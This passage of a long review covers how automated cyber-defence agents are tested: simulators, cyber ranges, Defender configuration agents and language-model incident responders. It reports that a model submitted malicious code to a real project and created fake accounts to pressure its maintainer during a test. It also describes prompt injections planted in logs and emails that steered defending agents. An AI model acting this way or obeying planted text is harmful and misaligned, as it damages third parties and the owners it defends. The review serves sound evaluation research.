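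One example from Arp and colleagues is a 119-minute recording of a small Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine smart devices. After 74 minutes, malicious software called Mirai begins to spread. Its creators had used the recording to test Kitsune, a detector that computes 115 features of each packet and feeds them through a collection of neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a rule that counts the packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm when the count is unusually high or low. With false alarms held to one in 1,000, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets and the counting rule caught 99.6%.

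The counting rule works because the recorded infection is easy to spot. Traffic volume changes sharply when the attack starts, and all the harmless activity seems to stop at the same moment, perhaps because the creators merged separate recordings. The recording is therefore too easy a test to show whether Kitsune's complexity helps it detect attacks. Arp and colleagues do not conclude that Kitsune is a bad detector, or suggest that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where the attack would probably be a tiny share of the traffic.

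A detector can also score well on a dataset by learning patterns unrelated to the threat. Arp and colleagues trained two detectors of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. Researchers can easily create this mixture by accident because of where such samples usually come from. The better detector found 96.4% of the malicious apps, but only 84.6% when both kinds came from Google's store. In the mixed-store data, one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so it had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

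They found the same fault in a dataset of code with and without security flaws, which matters for systems that repair code. Certain memory buffer sizes appeared almost only in the examples without flaws. A neural network trained on this data found 81.8% of the flaws, while a much simpler statistical model that ignored the overall order of the code found 96.3% at the same false-alarm rate. Testers can discover such shortcuts with little effort by running a simple model on the same data before they trust a high score.

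Even a perfect recording doesn't respond to what the system under test does, which matters more for autonomous defensive systems than for detectors. This makes recordings a reasonable way to test triage but a poor way to test containment. Suppose a system decides to isolate an infected camera at minute 75 of the Mirai recording. The remaining 44 minutes play unchanged, so the camera keeps sending packets, the attacker doesn't look for another way in, and nobody complains that the camera has stopped working. The tester learns when the system would have acted, but not whether the action would have stopped the attack or how much disruption it would have caused.

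### How a CAGE game works

A simulator can respond to the defender because it calculates the effect of each action. Much research on autonomous response uses CybORG, the simulator for the CAGE Challenges. These are public competitions organised by a defence research partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Entrants submit a defending program, usually called an agent, and the organisers run it against scripted attackers.

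The second challenge, from 2022, became a standard test. Its network has 13 computers in three zones separated by firewalls. Five are staff computers, four are in a zone of important servers (one of them is the defender's machine), and the other four include the operational server that the attacker tries to disrupt. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes how the attacker starts each game with full control of one staff computer, so the test doesn't cover the initial break-in.

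The attacker moves first each turn and can scan for computers, break into one, gain administrator rights on it or disrupt it. The defender then receives an observation of 52 bits, four for each computer, that summarises signs of attack. Some of these bits are wrong, because simulated staff trigger false alarms and some attacks leave no alert. The defender then chooses one of 145 actions. It can wait, examine a computer, remove malicious software, restore a computer to a clean state or set up a decoy service.

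The simulator works out the result and returns the reward, which is zero or negative, so a perfect game scores 0. The penalty grows with the attacker's level of access and the importance of the machine, and every restoration adds a further penalty because it interrupts users. Reinforcement learning trains agents on these penalties.

Three fixed attackers take part. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) describes B-line as already knowing the network layout and taking a nearly optimal route, with some randomness, to the operational server. Meander has to explore and tries to take over each zone before entering the next. The third attacker does nothing, so a defender that restores machines without cause loses points. Games last 30, 50 or 100 turns, and the final score is the sum of the average results for each combination of attacker and game length.

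In *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022), a defender that never acted scored −3,112, and one that could only restore machines scored −824. The organisers' own trained agent scored −95. The winning entry scored about −55, and the best entry by Wolk and colleagues came second with −57. They also trained an agent that was given error-free observations and the attacker's identity. It scored −55 as well, which suggests the game had little room left to measure improvement over the leading entries.

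### Training and testing on the same network

Entrants trained their agents on the same network and against the same attackers that the organisers used for scoring. A good result therefore showed that an agent had learned to handle that network and those attackers. Wolk and colleagues tested how much of this skill would carry over by running their six entries, without retraining, on three altered versions of the network.

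The first modified network had the names of four staff computers swapped, along with their operating systems and attack routes. The second had two servers swapped. Both had the same structure as the original network, so a person with an updated list of names would hardly have noticed a difference. The third had the same machines as the original, plus extra routes for the attacker from the staff computers to the servers.

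| Network | Agent placed 2nd in the competition | Agent placed 10th |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −57 | −73 |
| Four staff computers exchanged | −166 | −95 |
| Two servers exchanged | −172 | −166 |
| Extra attack routes | −71 | −74 |

The second-placed agent lost about three times as many points after either exchange. The restore-only defender, which had learned nothing about particular machines, stayed within a few percent of its original score. When the staff computers were exchanged, the agent that had come tenth was the best of the six.

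The agents were fragile because each bit of the observation is tied to a fixed machine. An agent learns what to do when, say, bit 17 changes, and if a different computer now occupies that position, the learned response is wrong. Decoys make this worse because each works only on certain operating systems. A decoy that the agent learned to place on one server may be useless on the server that now has its name.

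These figures probably overstate what would happen in practice. Wolk and colleagues consider the third network the most realistic, because defenders usually know what their machines run but not every route between them. On that network the second-placed agent lost only about a quarter more points. All six entries lost much of their advantage over the restore-only defender but still did far better than it on every altered network. Most of them also did worse against an attacker they had not trained on.

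Simulated attackers can be just as fragile. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained attacking agents on five versions of one network that differed only in their numerical addresses. On a sixth version, agents that relied on specific addresses did much worse. Agents built on large language models had the highest success rate there, but sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions. A defender that beats a learned attacker on a renumbered network may therefore have won only because the attacker failed to adapt to the new addresses.

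Adding or removing machines is a bigger change than renaming them, and most of these agents cannot handle it. The size of their neural network depends on the number of computers, so a new laptop would require a new agent. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) presents TERLA, a method meant to remove this restriction. It turns the observation into a graph of connected machines and condenses the graph into 70 numbers, however many machines there are. The agent then chooses among five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a fixed rule picks the machine based on its alerts.

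Dudman and Bull tested TERLA in the fourth CAGE Challenge, from 2024, which is more demanding than the second. Five agents defend separate parts of a network, and the number of active machines varies from game to game. Actions take time, and a restoration takes five turns. The score depends on both what the attacker has captured and whether simulated staff can reach the services they need. Dudman and Bull ran each kind of defender for 100 games of 500 turns.

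| Defender | Average score | Improvement over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 | 0% |
| Standard agents with TERLA's training rewards but not its other parts | −6,300 | 5% |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Standard trained agents | −2,825 | 58% |
| Separate TERLA agent for each part | −2,773 | 58% |
| One TERLA agent used for all parts | −2,048 | 69% |

The separate TERLA agents did no better than the standard ones, since scores vary by about 900 points from game to game and a 52-point difference is well within chance. The single agent's 777-point lead is too large to explain by chance. TERLA agents also intervened on only 6% to 7% of turns, compared with about a third for the standard agents. An owner worried that needless interventions will reduce availability may find this more attractive than the higher score.

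The title refers to "real-world computer networks", but Dudman and Bull trained and tested the agents in the same simulated challenge, and the single agent had practised on every part of the network that it later defended. The result shows that one agent can handle several layouts it has trained on, which the standard design does not allow. Unlike Wolk and colleagues, Dudman and Bull did not test the agent on a new layout. They propose a trial on an emulated network with a real intrusion detector, in which TERLA would only advise a human operator.

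### Choosing what to reward

In TERLA's results, standard agents trained on its simplified rewards did worse than agents acting at random. They had learned to collect a high reward in training, but that reward left out whether staff could reach their services, which was part of the competition's scoring.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) systematically studied the choice of rewards in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They needed a measure that did not depend on any of the reward rules, and they found that the usual count of compromised machines was unreliable. Simulators normally count at the end of a turn, so they miss any machine that the attacker takes and the defender cleans within the same turn. Bates and colleagues instead used the larger of the mid-turn and end-of-turn counts. If three machines are compromised halfway through a turn and two at the end, they record three.

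They first used Yawning Titan, a very simple simulator, with up to 50 machines in a line and an attacker whose attacks never fail. They trained agents 25 times under each reward rule and ran every trained agent for 1,000 games. Under the usual "dense" rules, the agent loses a point each turn for every compromised machine, sometimes with further penalties for its own actions. Under "sparse" rules, the agent scores nothing in most situations. One sparse rule gives a point only when no machine is compromised, and another also takes a point away when all machines are compromised.

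Agents trained with the second of these sparse rules averaged 2.0 compromised machines, while those trained with dense rules averaged more than six. But agents trained with a rule that only penalised the loss of the whole network did worst, averaging 10.3. As the defender improves, it loses the whole network less often, so it has fewer penalties to learn from. Simple rewards work well here partly because every game starts with a clean network, so the agent quickly learns what earns a point.

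The advantage was much smaller in the second CAGE network, where the reward for a clean state had to allow for an intruder on the staff computers, because every game starts there. Agents trained with this simpler reward averaged 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.41 for agents trained with the competition's standard rewards. Against the simpler-reward agents, the attacker gained administrator rights on the important servers 1.3 times per game instead of 21.8, but disrupted the operational server 0.28 times instead of 0.03. These agents also had more compromised machines in the worst 5% of games, 3.1 compared with 2.0.

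Bates and colleagues regard the agents trained with the simpler reward as closer to what a defender wants, because they mostly confine the intruder to staff computers. A factory that stops whenever its operational server stops might prefer the standard agents. The experiment shows that the reward changes what kind of damage an agent allows, but the network's owner has to decide which kind is worse.

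The order of moves had an even larger effect. In the 50-machine network, agents trained with the better sparse rule had an average of 0.9 compromised machines when the attacker always moved first. When the order varied, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, the average rose to 18. These agents had trained with the varying order, so unfamiliarity does not explain the rise. Strict alternation, which many simulators adopt for convenience, made the defender's task far easier.

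### Two parts of the gap

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's performance in a test environment and on a real network, into two parts. The virtualisation gap depends on how faithfully the environment reproduces machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from how the environment's designers represent defence as turns, observations, actions and rewards.

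The exchanged servers in the experiment by Wolk and colleagues illustrate the virtualisation gap. They imitate a simulator that has the wrong operating system on a server, so the agent learns to use decoys that fail on the real one. More accurate copies of the machines would solve that problem. They would not fix the order of moves, which belongs to the modelling gap, because an agent trained on exact replicas of a company's computers could still learn to expect intruders to wait their turn.

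Simulated networks also simplify what an agent observes. A single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of data, while the second CAGE Challenge describes each computer in four bits. Some compression is unavoidable, but Hicks and colleagues warn that it can leave an agent with less information than a human analyst would have. Some simulations also make every action take one turn, whereas scans and restorations on a real network may take seconds or much longer and overlap with whatever the attacker is doing. An agent trained with one-turn actions has had no reason to learn that a slow remedy may arrive too late.

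Training an agent on faithful copies of a network from the start would be too slow. Wolk and colleagues cite an attempt to train an attacking agent on a small network of virtual machines, where one game took 20 to 30 minutes. At 20 minutes each, a million games would take about 38 years on a single copy of the network. Hicks and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small, fast simulator and checking its behaviour against real software. They commend NASimEmu, which lets the same agent operate in a simulator and on virtual machines, and Cyberwheel, which builds its observations from existing detection tools.

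The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme has tried moving from a fast simulator to a more realistic test environment. The government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funds the programme, partly because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024) explains, the armed forces often can't send many skilled cyber defenders to the front line. Frazer-Nash Consultancy and partners built the agents, and the defence technology company QinetiQ evaluated them independently. The agents trained in a simulator called PrimAITE. QinetiQ then tested the one that performed best there in PalisAIDE, which uses virtual machines and physical hardware.

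Both environments represented a military communication network with ordinary users and two kinds of attacker. QinetiQ measured success by whether the users could still carry out four mission objectives, which is closer to what a commander cares about than a count of compromised machines. It compared the undisturbed network with the network under attack, both with and without the agent. It also ran the agent without an attack to see whether the defence did harm.

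The move exposed differences in how the two environments were configured, and QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust. Its April 2025 account gives no figures for the loss. Hicks and colleagues, relying on a report by a member of the programme, describe the transfer as a partial success that took considerable engineering work. This is encouraging for the method but is little evidence of how such an agent would perform on a live network.

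QinetiQ saved effort by testing only the winner from the PrimAITE simulator in PalisAIDE, the more realistic network, but a lower-ranked agent might have done better there. In the experiment by Wolk and colleagues, exchanging four staff computers was enough to put a tenth-placed agent ahead of the runner-up, and rankings could change as easily between PrimAITE and PalisAIDE.

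## Staged attacks on networks of working machines

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines on which testers carry out attacks. The machines run ordinary operating systems, so the attacker has to break into them, and a command to isolate one can fail. Such tests take time and equipment, and most trials of learned defenders on these networks have been small. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, a September 2026 study from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, used 37 machines and cites several earlier trials, all with fewer than ten.

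### Two hours on the Crate range

The attacks were staged on Crate, a cyber range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency built and maintains for security exercises. The network imitated one that an organisation might use to track maintenance, buy spare parts and store salary records. It had 16 staff computers, about a dozen servers and a separate group of monitoring machines that neither the attacker nor the defender could reach.

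The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses its next move from a pool of real attack techniques. The researchers used it in two configurations. The "guided" configuration ignores any machine that is not on the quickest route to the payroll server. According to *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate*, the published record of the runs, the "exploratory" configuration picks machines more randomly and has more techniques available, which makes it more flexible and less predictable. Each run lasted two hours because Lore needs about that long to reach its goals when unopposed.

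Wazuh, an open-source monitoring product, collected alerts from the machines. Every 30 seconds the defending program received any new alerts and could send one command, either to switch a machine off or to block its traffic with other parts of the network. It had no command to undo either action.

The researchers compared four automated defenders. One did nothing, and one contained whatever an alert pointed to. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, one with perfect alerts and the other with a 1% rate each of false and missed alerts.

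Both learned agents recognise a machine by its type and connections, not its name, so they don't need retraining when machines are added or removed. To test this, the researchers removed machines at random before some runs, and the scores did not change significantly. The test was easy because they removed at most three machines, none of them among the Guided attacker's targets.

Sweden's defence procurement agency, which designed the scenario, had rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The cost of one step is the sum of three parts:

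cost = Σ (C + I) for machines the attacker controls + Σ A for machines switched off + Σ A/2 for machines isolated

Suppose Lore controls the payroll server, which has a confidentiality rating of 2 and an integrity rating of 5. The defender has switched off the file server (availability 4) and isolated one staff computer (availability 5). The penalty for that step is (2 + 5) + 4 + 5/2 = 13.5 points. With a step every 30 seconds, a two-hour run has 240 steps, so if nothing changed, the total would be 3,240. The researchers report totals as negative numbers, called returns, so a return closer to zero is better.

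These ratings penalize containment heavily. The defender loses 7 points a step for a captured staff computer, 5 for one that is switched off and 2.5 for one that is isolated. If each state would last equally long and only that machine matters, switching it off improves the expected score only when the chance that the attacker had taken it is above 71%. For isolation the threshold is 36%. Switching off the file server never improves the expected score under these assumptions, because the defender loses 4 points a step whether the attacker has captured it or the defender has shut it down. Containment can still be worthwhile when it keeps the attacker from reaching other machines.

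### When doing nothing wins

The researchers carried out 134 runs, about 30 for each automated defender. Five people with log analysis experience also defended the network, three against the Guided attacker and two against the Exploratory one. They used Wazuh's dashboard and a web form to send the same two commands. The table shows average returns with simulated users on the network, and the part of each return that came from containment.

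| Defender | Guided: return | Guided: containment | Exploratory: return | Exploratory: containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −2,883 | 0 | −10,875 | 0 |
| People (three and two) | −2,956 | −815 | −2,875 | −1,069 |
| Learned agent, trained with false alerts | −5,812 | −4,157 | −8,597 | −5,565 |
| Rule-based agent | −9,525 | −8,046 | −12,157 | −10,107 |
| Learned agent, trained with perfect alerts | −13,205 | −11,770 | −14,270 | −12,456 |

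Doing nothing scored better than every automated defender against the Guided attacker. An undefended network lost about 12 points a step, which corresponds to fewer than two captured staff computers, so there was little damage to prevent. The best learned agent lost 4,157 points through its containment actions and reduced the attacker's damage by 1,228 points.

An undefended network lost about 45 points a step to the Exploratory attacker, equivalent to six or seven staff computers. Against this attacker, the same agent used up 5,565 points and saved 7,843, so whether the agent is worth having depends on the attacker. If an owner faced only these two attackers, the agent would be better than nothing if more than about 56% of the attacks were Exploratory.

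Against the Exploratory attacker, even the agent's lead over doing nothing is uncertain. The thirty runs were split between two attackers and between networks with and without users, leaving about eight for each combination. The agent's scores also varied greatly, because Lore got into the staff computers in some runs. The agent's lead of 2,278 points is about 1.3 times the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. It led by 3,241 points in the runs without users, which makes a real advantage more likely.

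Whether the best agent breaks even also depends on how heavily the ratings count captured machines. With users present, captured machines would have to count about 3.4 times as heavily for the agent to break even against the Guided attacker, but they could count 29% less and it would still break even against the Exploratory attacker. A company that cares more about stolen salary data than about losing email for an afternoon might reasonably choose ratings that favour the agent in both cases.

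The rule-based agent is a weak baseline because it reacts to every alert. The researchers did not try a less reactive rule, such as waiting for a second alert from the same machine. Outperforming this baseline shows that the learned agent is more selective than a program with no selectivity.

All five people did much better than the best agent's average. Against the Guided attacker their returns were −2,372, −2,999 and −3,497, so one of the three also beat doing nothing. Against the Exploratory attacker they were −3,133 and −2,617. Groups of three and two are too small to measure how much better people are than the agents. The two also worked from different information. The people could read the alerts in the dashboard, while the agents received a simplified version in which each alert became one of 11 kinds of attack step. The researchers wrote that translation by hand and preferred to include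 too many alerts rather than too few, so some of the agents' trouble with false alerts may come from the translation rather than from what they learned.

### The effect of simulated users

Each staff computer had a simulated user that exchanged emails, opened files and visited internal websites on a schedule. Occasionally, a simulated administrator logged in to other machines remotely and ran commands, much as an intruder would.

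These users made the automated defenders perform far worse against the Guided attacker. With users present, the average return fell from −3,214 to −5,812 for the best learned agent, from −4,721 to −9,525 for the rule-based agent, and from −6,307 to −13,205 for the agent trained with perfect alerts. A defender that did nothing scored almost the same with or without users, as it should.

For the best agent, the attacker's damage hardly changed when users were present (1,673 points without them, 1,655 with them). Its performance worsened entirely because of extra containment. In runs with neither an attacker nor a defender, the researchers had measured the chance of a false alert for a given attack step in each 30-second period. This chance averaged 1.7% without users and 3.3% with them, the latter more than three times the rate in the best agent's training.

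The defender can't undo a mistake, so a single one can lose it many points. If it wrongly isolates a staff computer after ten minutes, it loses 2.5 points for each of the remaining 220 steps, or 550 in all. Five such mistakes lose 2,750 points, nearly as many as an undefended network loses to the Guided attacker. In a real company someone would probably complain and get the computer reconnected, so the scoring may exaggerate the harm of an early error.

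Users made less difference against the Exploratory attacker, worsening the three active agents' returns by about 5% to 15%. The researchers suggest that this attacker's scans and failed connection attempts set off alerts across the staff computers even without users.

Every scored run included an attack, so the experiment did not measure what the agents would do without one. The containment penalties against the Guided attacker allow a rough estimate. Users added about 2,600 points to the best agent's penalty, and most of that would presumably remain if there were no attacker. Doing nothing for two hours without an attack would add no penalty. On a network that is not under attack most days, an agent this sensitive to false alerts would be hard to justify even if it did well in every attack.

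The realism of the simulated users also matters. Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025), in *PHASE*, found no existing way to measure it, so they built one. They recorded network connections at a university over three academic terms, and a panel of five specialists identified which devices were people's desktops and laptops and which were other machines, such as printers, thermostats and servers. A neural network trained on these records distinguished a day of human activity from a day of machine activity with more than 90% accuracy.

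A neural network rated the MITRE Caldera Human Plugin, a widely used program that imitates office workers by browsing the web and running commands, on a scale from 0 for a machine to 1 for a person. The plugin's average score was between 0.24 and 0.31, depending on which term's records the network had learned from. One sign that it was a machine was how little data it exchanged in the middle of the afternoon. Adding an hour's break after each batch of tasks raised the scores.

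The low scores may be partly because the plugin ran on virtual machines with a server version of Linux, and the training records counted servers as non-human. The scores also don't apply to Crate, which has its own simulated users. But if simulated users generally do less than real ones, they probably cause fewer false alerts too, so a defender would score too well on a range.

### Faults in the range itself

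The KTH researchers published a list of things that went wrong, several of which could have been mistaken for findings. In some runs, Lore malfunctioned and barely attacked. The researchers were testing only active defenders at the time and credited them with stopping it. They discovered the fault when the do-nothing defender also scored very well. From then on, they began each day by running Lore without a defender to confirm that its attacks worked.

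Some faults concerned the defender's commands. The first version of the isolation command also cut a machine off from the monitoring server, so the defender could no longer monitor any machine it isolated. Some commands never took effect because a message queue was full, but the scoring penalized the defender for containment from the moment it sent the command. The researchers also dropped a planned command for removing user accounts, because Lore usually takes over the main administrator account, and deleting that account breaks the machine.

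The simulated users could originally switch on a computer that was off, as a real employee would, so they kept undoing the defender's work. The researchers removed this ability, which made the experiment cleaner, but a defender in a real office would have to cope with people who switch their computers back on.

Two mistakes lasted for the whole evaluation. First, the server from which Lore started lacked the monitoring software it was supposed to have, and nobody noticed, so the defender could neither see nor contain that server. In the simulator where the agents had trained, a good defender could shut the attacker out completely, but on the range Lore could always keep scanning from its first machine and setting off more alerts. Second, alerts for connections to other parts of the network never reached the agents. Both mistakes probably hurt the active agents, which might do better in a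 corrected experiment.

A simulator would have hidden most of these problems, because its isolation commands always work and machines the defender switches off stay off. But an experiment with this many components can produce a false result without anybody noticing. The do-nothing defender was the most useful check against this.

### Agents that configure Microsoft Defender

Wazuh contained machines on Crate only when the defender sent a command. Commercial EDR products also block and contain automatically, so when an agent works through one, part of the defence comes from software the tester doesn't control. Prinos and Brush had this problem in May 2026 when they tested agents that choose settings for Microsoft Defender. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, the automated attack tool used in the experiment. The company benefits from the idea that defences need testing with such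 tools, though much of the paper is about how hard the results were to interpret.

The laboratory had eight machines, seven running Windows and one running Linux, on a practice network called Game of Active Directory. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation, and intruders often abuse it to move from one machine to another.

Each trial began with NodeZero attacking the network in its starting configuration. A language-model agent then received a record of the attack and of Defender's reactions, and chose from a catalogue of 26 protective settings. Most settings could block an activity, only log it, or be turned off. The test software applied the choices, waited for the machines to restart and launched NodeZero again. It then matched NodeZero's log against Defender's and gave the result to the agent for the next round. A trial ended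 when no suitable settings remained or after ten rounds. Each attack took one to two hours.

The laboratory had no real or simulated users, so a bad setting could not disrupt anyone's work. Prinos and Brush represented the risk of disruption with a budget of 0.66 per round for changing settings. Switching a setting from off to blocking took 0.33 from the budget, and switching it from logging to blocking took 0.20. These amounts reflect Microsoft's advice to log for 30 days before blocking anything. Such a budget limits how fast an agent can change settings, but it doesn't show whether a particular setting would stop the accounts department from opening its spreadsheets.

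Prinos and Brush compared agents running on two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Foundation-Sec-8B, Cisco's small model for security work. They ran 20 attacks across four pairs of trials, and in each pair both agents started from the same baseline attack. In six of the eight trials, the agent settled on the same three settings, although in one of the six it left two of them on logging only. Two of the settings protect the part of Windows that holds login secrets. The third blocks commands sent through PsExec and WMI, two tools for controlling Windows machines remotely.

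| Pair | Agent | Blocks from the agent's settings | Blocks from Defender's automation | Attack events prevented, baseline → last run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude | 14 | 794 | 2.6% → 0.8% |
| 1 | Cisco | 12 | 607 | 2.6% → 15.4% |
| 2 | Claude | 5 | 762 | 0.0% → 10.3% |
| 2 | Cisco | 3 | 1,563 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| 3 | Claude | 5 | 2 | 2.9% → 2.3% |
| 3 | Cisco | 6 | 17 | 2.9% → 2.9% |
| 4 | Claude | 6 | 36 | 3.2% → 2.2% |
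| 4 | Cisco | 0 | 926 | 3.2% → 3.8% |

The fourth pair shows why these figures can't rank the agents. The Cisco agent's only proposal was to leave one protection off, so it changed nothing, yet Defender prevented 3.8% of the recorded attack events in its last run. The Claude agent turned on three protections, while Defender prevented 2.2%. Prinos and Brush present the benchmark mainly as a way to learn how such tests go wrong, and they do not declare a winner.

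One of their three lessons is that a tester has to count the agent's blocks separately from the product's. After the baseline attacks, the settings the Claude agent chose produced 1.8% of all blocks in its trials, and the settings the Cisco agent chose produced 0.7% in its own. Defender's automation, which neither agent could configure, produced the rest. A tester who looked only at the total would have credited the agents with blocks that Defender made by itself.

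Defender's logs also proved more useful to analysts than to experimenters. For the two main blocking rules, Defender records a given process at most once an hour. NodeZero tried to steal stored login secrets 370 times, and the rule against this produced 55 log entries. None came within a minute of a matching theft, and at least 42 concerned routine Windows or Azure processes. The rule seems to have blocked mostly harmless activity.

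The rule against remote commands is harder to judge. It produced 47 entries for 66 attempts, and 19 of the entries named processes that NodeZero had started. Because of the hourly limit, one entry could represent one block or dozens. Prinos and Brush therefore recommend checking the product's log against the attacker's own record, and looking at which process triggered each rule, before deciding whether the rule works.

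### Automation that changes between runs

Defender itself changed during the experiment. In a baseline attack on 18 May, before any agent had changed a setting, its automation blocked 111 actions. Two days later, in the same laboratory with the same settings, it blocked 991, and new types of automatic block had appeared in the logs.

Microsoft may have changed the software in between, but alerts, isolations and risk scores left over from earlier attacks are another likely cause. Defender raises a machine's risk score as alerts accumulate and acts more readily against machines with high scores. After the first two pairs of trials, Prinos and Brush began clearing all three between runs, and the next two baselines had only 2 and 71 automatic blocks. Even with clearing, automatic blocks in the fourth pair rose from 71 in the baseline to 924 in the next run, although the Cisco agent changed nothing.

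In early trials, the automation had stopped attacks so soon that several runs in a row produced almost no data. Alerts from previous runs had made the laboratory's machines look high-risk, so Defender contained user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero from stealing login secrets and moving between machines. A customer under attack would welcome this response, as QNET presumably did when Defender isolated its infected computer. But if the automation stops an attack at the start, the tester can't find out whether the agent's settings would have stopped it later. The result was also partly an artefact of the schedule, since few real networks suffer the same break-in repeatedly within nine days.

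In the attacks after the baselines, Defender's automation contained essentially one account, the one NodeZero had used to get its first foothold. It did not contain the several other accounts that NodeZero went on to use, including administrator accounts. This selectivity could affect any comparison, because the counts might have been quite different if NodeZero had started with a different account.

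Prinos and Brush left the automation on. Full automation is Microsoft's default, so measuring the agent alone would describe a product that many customers don't run. They recommend reporting the contributions of the agent and the automation side by side, with extra runs in which one or the other is disabled. They switched off Defender's cloud-based protection because Microsoft updates it continually and they could not hold it constant. This made the experiment less realistic but more controlled, though the product they tested still wasn't stable.

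Both experiments attacked only machines set up for the purpose, but a range protects outsiders only while it is closed off from them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models' hacking skills with internet access switched on. AISI (2026) reported that October that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during the test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no real-world harm. Tests can also be connected to the internet by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a misconfiguration had put supposedly offline tests on the internet.

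## Language-model responders in staged incidents

The learned agents on the Crate range received each alert as one of 11 kinds of attack step. A language-model agent reads the text of the alert and can request other evidence, such as more log entries or the email that started the incident. It can therefore use details that fixed categories leave out, but it also reads any text the attacker has written there.

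### From an alert to a decision

The agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model an alert, instructions and a list of tools. The model writes a request, for example to search for every login by one account in the past hour, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop ends when the model reaches a verdict or runs out of permitted requests. In triage, the verdict is whether to close the alert or escalate it to a person. An agent with containment tools can also act on its verdict.

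*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes an agent investigating an alert about a successful login to a mail server. The agent's searches returned seven successful logins to the same account in three minutes, all from one internal address. It concluded, with a stated confidence of 0.95, that a script was using a stolen password. A second agent read the same records and pointed out that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same traces. A mail program had in fact caused the logins. If the first agent had been able to disable accounts by itself, it would have locked an employee out over normal activity.

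### The right machine and the wrong one

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured how often such mistakes happen when the agent can act. The test is a simulator in which an attacker sends a deceptive email, uses the stolen login, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. A second language model plays the attacker, choosing from the moves the simulator allows at each stage. The defender has 15 steps to search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains, reset accounts and submit a report. Barnes judged containment by the defender's actions, not by its report.

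Four models each played 40 episodes. All of them identified the true threat when they acted, but they often acted against something harmless as well.

| Model | Average reward | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong, as a share of episodes with containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |
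| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |

The share of all 40 episodes with a wrong containment ranged from 45% for Sonnet 4.5 to 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it investigated for longer and acted wrongly in fewer episodes. But when it did contain something, it made a wrong containment about as often as the other models (fifth column), and the differences are small enough to be chance. Its lower total comes mostly from the 15 episodes in which it contained nothing, although every episode included a real attack.

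The models fetched trusted evidence about the machine, domain or account concerned before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. They averaged a little over four wrong actions for every ten correct ones, with hardly any difference between models.

The reward hid all this. Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with a wrong containment and the lowest reward, while GPT-5.2 had the most and came second. A correct containment earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 0.5 and every step costs 0.1. If an action has a probability p of being correct, its expected value is

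p − 0.5 × (1 − p) − 0.1 = 1.5p − 0.6

The expected reward for isolating a machine is positive whenever p, the probability that it is compromised, is above 40%, so a reward-maximising agent should isolate some machines that are probably harmless. The simulator also caps the total penalty for each type of wrong action. Once the cap is reached, another wrong action loses only the points deducted for taking a step, so a 10% chance of being right is enough to justify acting. An agent that contains nothing earns no points for containment, but it isn't penalised for letting the attack continue.

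Barnes acknowledges that a model can earn a high reward by trying every available action, and advises against using the reward alone to decide whether to deploy it. Barnes's preliminary training run supports this advice, since a small open model trained on these rewards made a correct containment in 47.5% of episodes and a wrong one in 70%.

The emails and logs also contained prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in text hoping a model will obey them. Barnes counted a violation when an agent used a detail, such as a domain name, that had appeared only in the planted text. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions worked in at most 7% of cases, while injections written to resemble ordinary security material worked in 15% to 25%. An attacker could use the same method to make the defence harm its owner, for instance by planting the name of a payroll server in a log and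 suggesting that the server is infected.

OpenSec covers only one pattern of attack, and its agents work from logs and messages in a simulator, so a containment command never fails or disconnects a real person. No human analysts played the same episodes, so we don't know how many wrong containments a careful person would make with 15 steps and the same evidence. Barnes describes the evaluation set as having 20 incidents at the difficulty tested, but elsewhere refers to 40. If each model played 20 incidents twice, the results are weaker evidence than 40 separate incidents would provide. All four developers have since released newer models. The experiment is weak evidence about the error rate of any agent on sale now, though it is good evidence that identifying the attacker and avoiding wrong containments are separate skills.

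### Two sets of alerts

SIR-Bench has far more cases than OpenSec, but the agent it tests only gives a verdict. Begimher and colleagues, who built SIR-Bench, work for Amazon Web Services and tested the company's own agent. They drew 129 patterns from internal incident records, removed customer details, rebuilt similar systems in a cloud account and attacked them from another account. A language model then wrote variations with different names, regions and techniques, and security engineers rejected about 15% of these variations.

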